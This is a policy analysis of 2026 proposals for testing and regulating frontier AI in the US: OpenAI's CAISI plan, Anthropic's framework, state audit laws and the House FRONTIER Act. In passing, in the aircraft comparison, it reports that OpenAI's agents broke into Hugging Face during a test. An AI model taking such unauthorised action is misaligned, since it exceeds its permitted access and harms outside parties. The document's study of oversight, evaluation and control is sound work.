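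CAISI would have to finish its evaluation within a set period, whose length OpenAI leaves to Congress. If it missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. New versions of a model would need another evaluation only above certain thresholds, so companies could keep releasing small improvements quickly.

OpenAI's proposal is clearer about timing than S. 2938 and gentler on developers, though neither sets a pass mark. The proposal would do more to inform the public because it would require companies to publish the findings, whereas under S. 2938 the formal report goes only to the developer and no one has to publish it. Since the duty to publish would fall on companies, a White House instruction to CAISI to keep quiet would not by itself keep the findings secret. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to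 stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers a separate incentive to have their systems tested.

### How much depends on CAISI's capacity

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the proposed duty is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, because companies can release their models anyway if the agency is too busy. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and CAISI can evaluate two models at once and needs 20 days for each. If three companies submit models on the same day, CAISI can't start the third evaluation until day 20 or finish it until day 40. The third company can release its model on day 30, with the evaluation half done.

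Competing companies release models close together, so such queues are likely. OpenAI's paper also leaves open what happens if the developer causes the delay, for instance by supplying a working copy of the model late. "Other constraints" might cover that unless Congress wrote the exception more narrowly.

CAISI's capacity also affects timing, because the duty would begin only when CAISI was ready, and the paper doesn't specify who would decide that. Congress might displace the state laws before then, and Khan warns of a gap in which California's law no longer applies and the federal system cannot yet function. OpenAI does ask for the whole federal framework to be in place before preemption, but Congress could enact a framework long before an agency has the staff to run it.

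CAISI's recent history supports her concern. The think tank IFP put CAISI's operational budget at only $15 million. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to MeriTalk, he was the second director to leave within three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Khanna's August letter cited reports that the White House had forced both directors out.

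More money is a plausible remedy with support in both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed it. FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew it because nobody could yet tell how much the agency would need. Khan thinks hiring would be the harder problem at that level of funding. Running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap, but the people who know how to design them can earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

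The 40 evaluations completed by May suggest that the task is not hopeless. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that government staff might assess all of them directly, without the network of certified private assessors that OpenAI also wants. She also proposes that a missed deadline lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example above, one ten-day extension would let CAISI finish the third evaluation. Developers would still know the latest possible date, which addresses OpenAI's reasonable fear that an understaffed agency could delay a harmless product indefinitely.

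Some of the proposal's weakness would remain even if Congress funded CAISI well. If the agency finished on day 20 and found that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the developer could still release the model. It would have to publish the finding, which few companies would want to do, and might face lawsuits if people died. Khan considers mandatory publication and the threat of lawsuits workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because compensation does not undo them. She also sees value in not letting a single government censor block a company's release.

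There are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the companies whose models it evaluates. A larger staff could do that work sooner, but CAISI would still need to keep the final say over what counts as dangerous.

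## The argument over moving from disclosure to targeted regulation

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory evaluation and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed mandatory evaluation without a government veto. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. They also went well beyond what Anthropic had wanted a year earlier, when it argued against rigid government standards. Amodei's essay and the policy framework Anthropic published with it are proposals with no legal force. California's SB 53, which was already in force, required disclosure and left testing to the developer.

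### How Anthropic's position changed

In its August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. After the veto, in *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and offered its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for a law. Under the policy's "if-then" structure, the company must apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

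Anthropic wanted a law requiring companies to publish their safety and security policies and their test results, with some way to check both. It already thought this would not be enough, because companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Regulators might therefore list the dangers a policy had to address, or set standards for it to meet, but Anthropic said it was uncertain about the mechanism.

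Anthropic's evidence at that time was mostly about general skill. In a year, the best score on a set of real coding problems had risen from about 2% to 49%. On the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, it had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, close to the human experts' 81.2%. But Anthropic conceded that models still gave an attacker relatively little help beyond what existing software and the internet offered. It also repeated a warning, made about a year earlier, that real risks from hacking and from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons might arrive within two to three years, meaning between late 2025 and late 2026.

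By July 2025 Anthropic was asking for less than it had before. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed disclosure as an interim step while industry, governments and academics worked out standards. It argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, it did ask for developers to give more detail about their tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

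Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives two explanations for the focus on disclosure in these years, and they don't quite match. The first is that transparency laws were "not enough" but felt like all that was politically possible while most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. The second is that disclosure was the right choice at the time, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and a mandate might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The October 2024 post fits the first explanation better, and the July 2025 post fits the second. Under the first explanation, a change in the political mood is enough to justify moving beyond disclosure, while under the second, the tests must also have improved.

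Amodei says the evidence has changed, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary on Anthropic's website, reports that the model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the Trump administration, which had no wish to do the company favours, took such models seriously enough to write the June executive order about them. The danger also appeared within the period Anthropic had forecast.

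This evidence concerns only hacking, one of the four risks for which Anthropic wants mandatory tests. The others are biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Mythos Preview therefore strongly supports a mandatory cyber test, but the rest of the proposal still relies partly on a forecast. Anthropic's forecast about hacking was fairly accurate, which is some reason to take the others seriously.

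The framework is more cautious than the essay, whose comparison to aircraft might lead a reader to expect that every model would need clearance before launch. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to test their own models and, starting within six months of the law's enactment, to "regularly" engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. Developers would have to issue these reports only every six months, and no provision requires them to wait for the evaluator's opinion before releasing a model. The framework lists the power to block a model under "possible approaches", with a choice of remedies and limits.

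### What disclosure leaves undone

Publication can reveal that a safety policy is bad, but someone still has to correct it. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from setting a low standard and meeting it. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* objects that the law expects companies to describe what they are doing "rather than prove that what they are doing actually works". The essay also gives SB 53 a score of 1.75 out of 5 against a list of principles for responsible AI, but the score is not very informative because any narrow law would do badly against a long list.

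The essay's comparisons with other fields are more useful. Financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity, so a disclosure law can leave a problem in place. But these cases don't show that a performance standard would have solved it. Banks also had to meet capital requirements in 2008, and those did not prevent the crash either. The essay also credits SB 1047 with barring models that failed "defined safety tests", although the final bill defined no tests.

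A better reason to doubt that published reports will make AI developers more careful is that even well-informed customers have little incentive to pay for other people's safety. A shopper who ignores a nutrition label mostly harms her own health. But when a business chooses a cheaper, less carefully tested model, it keeps the savings, while the people who might die in an epidemic or a cyberattack on a hospital usually had no part in the purchase.

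Competition makes this worse, as Anthropic warned when it endorsed SB 53. Suppose two companies finish similar models on the same day. One spends six weeks testing with outside biologists and the other spends one, so the careful company loses five weeks of sales. A disclosure law lets the public compare the two reports afterwards, but the other company has still released its model first. If the law required the same tests of both, testing carefully would not put a company behind.

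The last part of the case concerns harm that nobody can undo. As Khan argued about OpenAI's proposal, compensation does not undo a catastrophe, and even a very rich company could not pay for a pandemic. Hoque argues in *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* that AI models can't be recalled after release. He overstates the problem for models that run on the developer's own computers, since Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. But he is right about models whose weights strangers have already downloaded, and for those a check after release comes too late.

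Support for going beyond disclosure crosses party lines. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that Janet Vestal Kelly of Alliance for a Better Future, which campaigns for conservative causes, called government vetting of models "welcome news". But the argument for a mandate depends on tests being able to find the danger, and many opponents start by denying that they can.

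### Whether the science can support a rule

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that a government programme could certify a model as "safe". Its paper *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* notes, for example, that developers have full access to their models and still can't predict or eliminate hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes make. The paper concludes that a safety certificate would offer at most a false sense of security.

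The immaturity of testing science is a good objection to requiring safety certificates. It is a weaker objection to a duty to test backed by a power to stop models found to be dangerous, because a test can show that a model has an ability more reliably than it can show that the model lacks one. One well-documented case of a model guiding a novice through making a nerve agent may be enough to show the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. A law that blocks a release after a finding of danger needs only a demonstration of the ability, but a law that demands proof of safety needs evidence that the ability is absent, which current tests can rarely provide. The first law is still the weaker one, because it lets through any danger the testers miss.

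The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, favours staying with disclosure for now. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms" and for producing information that lawmakers can use later. It points out that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, so a legislature that wrote some now would be guessing.

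The foundation has doubts about disclosure too. It worries that companies will file reports that meet the requirement without improving anyone's understanding. If that happens, it warns, legislators may turn to "heavier tools". It also expects the computing threshold to become outdated, because algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after 32 months a developer could match the capability of a 10^26-operation model with a quarter of the computing and fall outside the law.

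After Mythos Preview, it is harder to call the hacking risk hypothetical. But the Reason Foundation and Anthropic both recommended gathering evidence first, and neither said how much evidence would justify the next step. Amodei can therefore treat the discovery of thousands of vulnerabilities as the moment to act, while an opponent can count it as more data for a process that has only just begun.

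Another objection comes from Anthropic's experience. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei writes that when the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Legislators need much longer to rewrite a statute than Anthropic needs to rewrite its policy, so a bad test could stay compulsory for years.

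The usual solution is to put the duty in the statute and leave the methods to an agency or to expert evaluators. Anthropic's framework mostly does this, and an annual review would update the criteria for which developers it covers. Leaving the methods out of the statute helps with outdated tests, but it gives officials more discretion, which is what people who fear political misuse worry about most. Legislators can limit that discretion only by accepting a greater risk of outdated tests, so how much discretion is tolerable depends partly on how quickly the tests are changing.

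### Incumbents, self-interest and foreign rivals

Large companies can afford tests and lawyers more easily than startups, so AEI expects pre-release approval to favour them. Some critics suspect that this is the purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, gets rules written to suit itself.

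Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post. He called a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

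The framework's thresholds support him. The framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties under Part 1, which covers developers, however large its model was. The simple form of the accusation, that Anthropic wants rules only it can afford so as to keep startups out, doesn't fit this text.

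A subtler version of the self-interest objection is harder to dismiss. Anthropic already does much of what it proposes, so the law would probably cost it less than it would cost a large rival that tests less. A challenger would also take on the full set of duties just as it became big enough to compete. Exempting small companies creates a safety risk too, since one of them could build a dangerous model without having to test it. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. Still, we can't judge whether a proposal would work from the company's motives, and Anthropic could gain from a rule that also protected the public.

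Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, answers Sacks with the example of restaurants. San Francisco's food safety and labour rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but thousands of restaurants are a poor guide to an industry with perhaps five leading companies, where the loss of one would matter. His other example, car manufacturing, is closer because it is somewhat concentrated. Kahn says regulation is not the main reason for that concentration, but he offers no evidence.

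Sacks also objects that models would wait in long queues for testing. He expects the delay to handicap the United States against China because China "will not adopt the same constraints". According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, Trump shelved the May draft of the executive order after Sacks warned him that it would slow innovation.

Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict controls on nuclear material. But China's compulsory pre-launch assessment mainly checks for prohibited content, so Sacks is right that Chinese companies would not face the same burden.

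How much the competition objection matters depends on how long the tests take. In 2024 Anthropic answered it by saying that quick tests should identify models that can't cause a catastrophe and spare them further delay. That would help the makers of ordinary models but do less for the most capable models, which matter most in a race with China and are the least likely to pass a quick test. Amodei's other answer is to keep advanced chips out of China so that American companies have a large enough lead to allow time for testing, which means the safety policy partly depends on the export policy working.

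### Capture and political misuse

The White House opposes mandatory vetting in principle. At the start of the executive order of 2 June, it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said that the administration was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

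The same administration forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline ten days after signing the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the episode as a warning against giving any agency power over releases. It expects that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, would punish companies that are out of political favour. It considers this danger especially high for a product that can create expressive content.

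The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says that China's registration and safety reviews began as light requirements imposed after release, but that regulators later started withholding approval from models on ideological grounds. It fears that an American president who controlled access to the market could extract concessions from developers in the same way.

These fears are reasonable, but the Fable episode supports both sides of the argument. It happened two days after Amodei's essay, when Congress had given no agency the power to block unsafe models, and the lack of such a law did not protect Anthropic. The government used export rules that contain no test for whether a model is dangerous. In June the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) set aside the question of who was right and complained that the country had "no neutral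 way to settle it".

Informal pressure also outlasted the order against Anthropic. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that AI companies needed to keep the government happy, even though the executive order was voluntary. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. A company in this position doesn't know what officials want and has no decision to appeal.

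Anthropic's framework suggests several limits on a statutory power. The agency might have to go to court to obtain a remedy. It could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could seek fast judicial review. These limits would have made an order based on a verbal account of a jailbreak much harder to justify. They would also slow the government in a real emergency, so the framework would allow temporary orders against imminent risks. Officials could abuse those orders.

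Even a careful new statute would leave the old powers in place. Unless Congress also narrowed export law, an official who could not meet the statute's conditions for blocking a model could try another export letter. People who support a statute because of what happened to Fable therefore need it to limit the government's other ways of blocking models too.

The choice of which risks a law covers also matters for free speech. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has little to do with political opinions. The European Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation of large populations, which is much closer to ordinary argument and persuasion. Cato's objection would be stronger against an American law that included that category.

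Companies might also capture their evaluators. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that developers could shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Pooled funding could stop an evaluator from depending on one customer. These measures do less to address the small pool of experts, many of whom may hope to work for the companies they assess.

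### Aircraft and medicines as models

Amodei wants to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The comparison has some merit because few companies build large aircraft, testing happens before passengers board, and regulators can ground an aircraft type that turns out to be unsafe.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker when it comes to what testers would measure. Engineers can calculate the load that a wing must bear and test a wing beyond it, but nobody has an equivalent figure for loss of control. Passengers also rarely try to make an aircraft fail, whereas some users persistently try to get around a model's safeguards. And an aircraft in its hangar endangers hardly anyone, but a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a certificate at the point of sale would have come too late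 to prevent it. Amodei accepts that his comparison may not last, and writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

Some critics think he should already be treating them that way. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* argues the position of the campaign group ControlAI, that governments must restrict the development of very powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. Otherwise, Amadori argues, even a coalition of democracies would cut corners to win the race, and the losing side would have a reason to attack first. Amadori quotes another critic, Nate Soares, who dismissed the essay's treatment of loss of control as "one throwaway line".

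Soares undersells the proposal, which makes loss of control one of only four risks that developers must test for. But the criticism about development is sound, though limited. The framework would require developers to report on risky internal models, yet its main remedies are fines and restrictions on deployment. Amadori's alternative would need an agreement between governments that distrust each other, including the United States and China, while a testing law needs only one legislature. Someone who shares his fears could still support testing as a first step, as long as it did not replace the larger aim.

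Drug regulation is the other popular comparison, and Hoque notes that Senator Blumenthal has proposed it as a model for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as required experiments and a government licence that depends on them. The paper argues that a simplistic version would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain for anyone to attach reliable probabilities to them, and the risks may spread from one person to another. No trial can measure how often a model would help to start a pandemic, whereas a drug trial can count side effects among its volunteers.

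Time is another difference. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months and have countless harmless uses, all of which would have to wait for approval. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulators, which he considers too slow. On that timetable, a model would be obsolete long before regulators approved it. The delays in recent American proposals are much shorter. A 30-day test would take up between 7% and 10% of a model's life if it lasted 10 to 15 months, which is a real burden but a far smaller one than a drug trial.

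The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, draws a different lesson from medicine, arguing in *Lessons from the FDA Model* that developers should have to explain what a system is good for as well as where it fails. That would be close to impossible for a general-purpose model, since nobody can list all its uses. But tests for catastrophic risk leave out benefits, which is a serious omission in cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can do more good than harm if hospitals get it before criminals do.

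### Duties that wait for evidence

Several proposals fall between disclosure alone and approval for every model. One would write Anthropic's if-then structure into law. For example, a statute could require outside evaluation and stronger safeguards only for models that can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software without human help. Developers of weaker models would have no extra duties, which partly addresses the concern about regulating hypothetical harms.

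Such a law requires some testing from the start, because someone has to check whether a model has reached the trigger. If the law leaves that check to developers, a company can avoid the heavier duties by testing less thoroughly. A workable version would probably need a quick screening test for every covered model, followed by a longer evaluation for those that show worrying abilities. Lawmakers would also have to set triggers for risks that nobody can yet measure well, such as loss of control.

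Anthropic's framework offers a looser version, in which policymakers start with a lighter-touch model and revisit that choice as capabilities advance and evaluators gain experience. It doesn't specify what should prompt the next step. Congress would have to legislate again in time, and Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluation duty would start once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. A dangerous model could easily appear before then, and a trigger based on danger would make evaluation mandatory at that point, while OpenAI's would postpone it.

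Others would keep testing voluntary. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May, in *Kicking the Tires*, that the administration lacked the authority to require developers to undergo vetting, and that CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency could offer voluntary testing with their existing tools. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Pre-approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026), also prefers collaboration with CAISI to what it sees as Europe's adversarial approach. Voluntary testing would suit a company that wants help finding flaws, but the company that most needs testing may decline it. Since June, developers have also had reason to wonder how free they are to decline.

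Carvao thinks mandatory testing is compatible with innovation if it is narrow, fast and run by experts, but risky if it lacks statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines, appeal rights and protection from political interference. A law that met these conditions would answer many of the objections, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence justified heavier duties. A statute that relied on a classified benchmark, as the June order does, could respond quickly to a new danger, but the public could not check the decision, and a developer could check it only as far as the government chose to share its assessment.

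## Outside audits in Illinois, California and the House FRONTIER Act, June to November 2026

California's legislators removed an outside audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. In 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill introduced in July 2026, would also require audits and would make the very largest developers pay for a second outside check on whether their precautions are good enough. One of its two lead sponsors was still rewriting it at the beginning of December. If it passed as introduced, it would also stop states from enforcing much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

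### Auditors under state law

SB 315 passed the Illinois legislature in the spring of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the bill awaited signature, groups it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bill requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, report on new models and file ownership details with the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. By late July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were listing SB 315 among the state laws their bill would affect.

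Illinois adds an outside audit to this pattern. Because developers still write their own frameworks, an auditor will probably spend most of its time comparing a company's conduct with its promises. An auditor would probably catch Company A from the earlier example, which skipped a test it had promised, but not Company B, which had promised very little. Illinois has no system for licensing auditors, so the value of an audit will depend heavily on whom the company hires.

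Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who checks AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models as acceptably safe, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. The certifiers would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which is harder than checking whether it followed its own commitments. AB 1405 would have required outside auditors of AI systems to register with a state agency and follow rules on independence, but would not have set a safety standard for the systems they examined.

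Virginia's legislature dropped a plan to license independent verification organisations and instead enacted SB 384, which requires a state commission to study the idea.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them in releasing the 269-page text, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered subjects such as school curricula, layoffs and fraud.

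The sponsors split up the draft because, as a single bill, it might have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

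The sponsors changed a good deal in those seven weeks. The table compares the draft, as described in the June *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, with the text introduced in July.

| | Great American AI Act, discussion draft of 4 June | FRONTIER Act, bill of 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
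| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Only the top tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the licensed verifier checks | Compliance and adequacy | Adequacy; a separate auditor checks compliance |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None in the summary | Yes |
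| State laws | A three-year bar on laws that specifically regulate model development | A permanent bar on new duties in three subject areas |

Some of these changes make the bill stricter, but applying the licensed verifier requirement to fewer companies loosens it. The June draft would have required a company with $2 billion in revenue to get a judgment on whether its precautions were adequate, while the July bill would require only a compliance audit.

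The July text also drops the draft's whistleblower protection, which covered contractors as well as employees. It authorises no money for the new under secretary's office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Critics of OpenAI's June proposal had warned that a federal duty is only as strong as the agency responsible for it, and the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, and would then have to license verifiers, read their reports and review every developer's incident reports.

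### Three tiers of developer

The text of the House FRONTIER Act sorts companies into tiers by computing, revenue and spending. Each higher tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
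| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published framework; an annual compliance audit; confidential summaries of risk from internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |

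The dollar figures are totals for the company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A developer that had spent $4 billion in three years and earned $100 million would be in the middle tier, but it would be exempt from SB 53's heavier duties because its annual revenue is below $500 million. In this respect the bill answers the complaint that revenue is a poor sign of how dangerous a company's models are.

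It only partly answers the complaint, because a company must pass both tests to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory that spent $4 billion and sold nothing would stay there. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a framework or be audited, even if it had built a very capable system for its own research. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but cannot lower them. As algorithms become more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing and money. To cover those models, the under secretary would have to ask Congress to amend the law. The sponsors probably wanted to reassure smaller companies that an agency could not gradually extend the rules to them.

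### The annual audit: did the company keep its word?

The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The framework would have to explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, assesses each model against them and uses the results to decide on deployment and internal use. It would also have to explain how the company uses a third party to assess the danger and the safeguards. This item is worded as if every developer uses a third party, whereas under SB 53 a developer can satisfy the equivalent item by stating that it uses none.

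The bill leaves the thresholds to the developer, as SB 53 does, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Company B's promise to use appropriate methods might not meet such requirements. How much this adds would depend on the regulations, which could require measurable thresholds and tests of the unrestricted model, or could only restate the statute.

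The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The audit report must describe and explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety, but does not need a licence.

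Developers must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. They may require the auditor to read sensitive material on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets that foreign governments would like to have, but they also make it harder to check a long series of test results, and the bill does not require the restrictions on this auditor to be narrow. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A violation can cost up to $1 million for each day it continues, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

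### The IVO assessment: are the precautions good enough?

An independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which compliance audits do not assess. The IVO would examine the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to detected risks. Its review would cover internal use as well as public release.

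The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will contribute to a pandemic costing $10 trillion. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would fail if the chance were 1 in 50, because the expected loss would be $200 billion.

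The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and an IVO could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But any version of the comparison needs an estimate of the probability, which current tests can't provide. They may show that a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, but not how many people will try, get past the safeguards or succeed. In the example, the verdict depends on whether the chance is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 50, and two competent assessors could easily disagree by more than that.

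Oddly, a sufficiently useful model can also pass while lacking a cheap safeguard, because the standard compares the model's total benefits with its remaining risk. If spending $1 million more would halve the risk of the pandemic, most people would expect the company to spend it, but the definition does not clearly require this once the benefits outweigh the risk. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have suited this case better, because a court could ask whether an obvious precaution was missing. However, the FRONTIER Act's standard does let an assessor credit a model for the good it does, unlike tests for danger alone.

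The standard does not include a list of compulsory tests. Each organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it would check that companies correct problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. The under secretary could license an organisation only after finding that it had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks. Testing methods could change without an act of Congress, which addresses the concern that a statute would lock in bad tests. Two IVOs might also examine similar models in quite different ways, and under the July text each developer would choose which one to hire.

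The main risk for an IVO would be losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's methods become obsolete, if it loses its independence, or if the models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Injured people could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

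Firms may need that immunity to enter the business, since a single claim after a pandemic could ruin a firm of any size. But it is in tension with how Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom welcomed the bill, describes verifiers. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, he calls them "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, verifiers would be accountable to the under secretary, mostly after an outcome has occurred.

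### Access, reports and the 72-hour referral

Very large developers must, on request, give their IVO access to the unredacted materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needs for its work. Security rules must be narrowly tailored, which is a stricter limit than the one on restrictions for the annual auditor. The IVO must disclose any important restrictions on its access in its report. The bill does not mention the version of a model without safeguards. An IVO could argue that this version is a "system" or "information" necessary for the assessment, while a company could argue that its own test results are sufficient.

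The IVO reports at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risk warrants it. It sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to comment on that response. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

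Between regular reports, an IVO must send a supplement within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has shown an unexpected ability. The under secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

A company that refuses access or fails to reply to a report faces penalties of up to $1 million a day. The list of violations does not include ignoring the IVO's recommendations. The developer has to describe its plans for corrective action, and the IVO has to say whether they are adequate, but the bill does not clearly require the developer to carry them out. (One clause requires the under secretary to make rules about circumstances "mandating corrective action", but it appears among the rules for licensing IVOs.) A developer could reply that it disagreed with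 every recommendation, publish the unfavourable report and carry on, though bad publicity, worried customers and future lawsuits might well change its mind.

An IVO's findings lead to stronger action only if it determines that a model's precautions are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours start at the determination, so the deadline does not limit how long the IVO can take to reach one.

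### Why none of this amounts to approval

Under the July text, a developer can release a model without official clearance and without waiting for an outside assessment. The developer must publish a report on the model "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report must include the results of the assessments the developer carried out under its framework, but no result bars the release. If a deployment is kept confidential on security grounds, the developer can send the report to the under secretary and publish it later.

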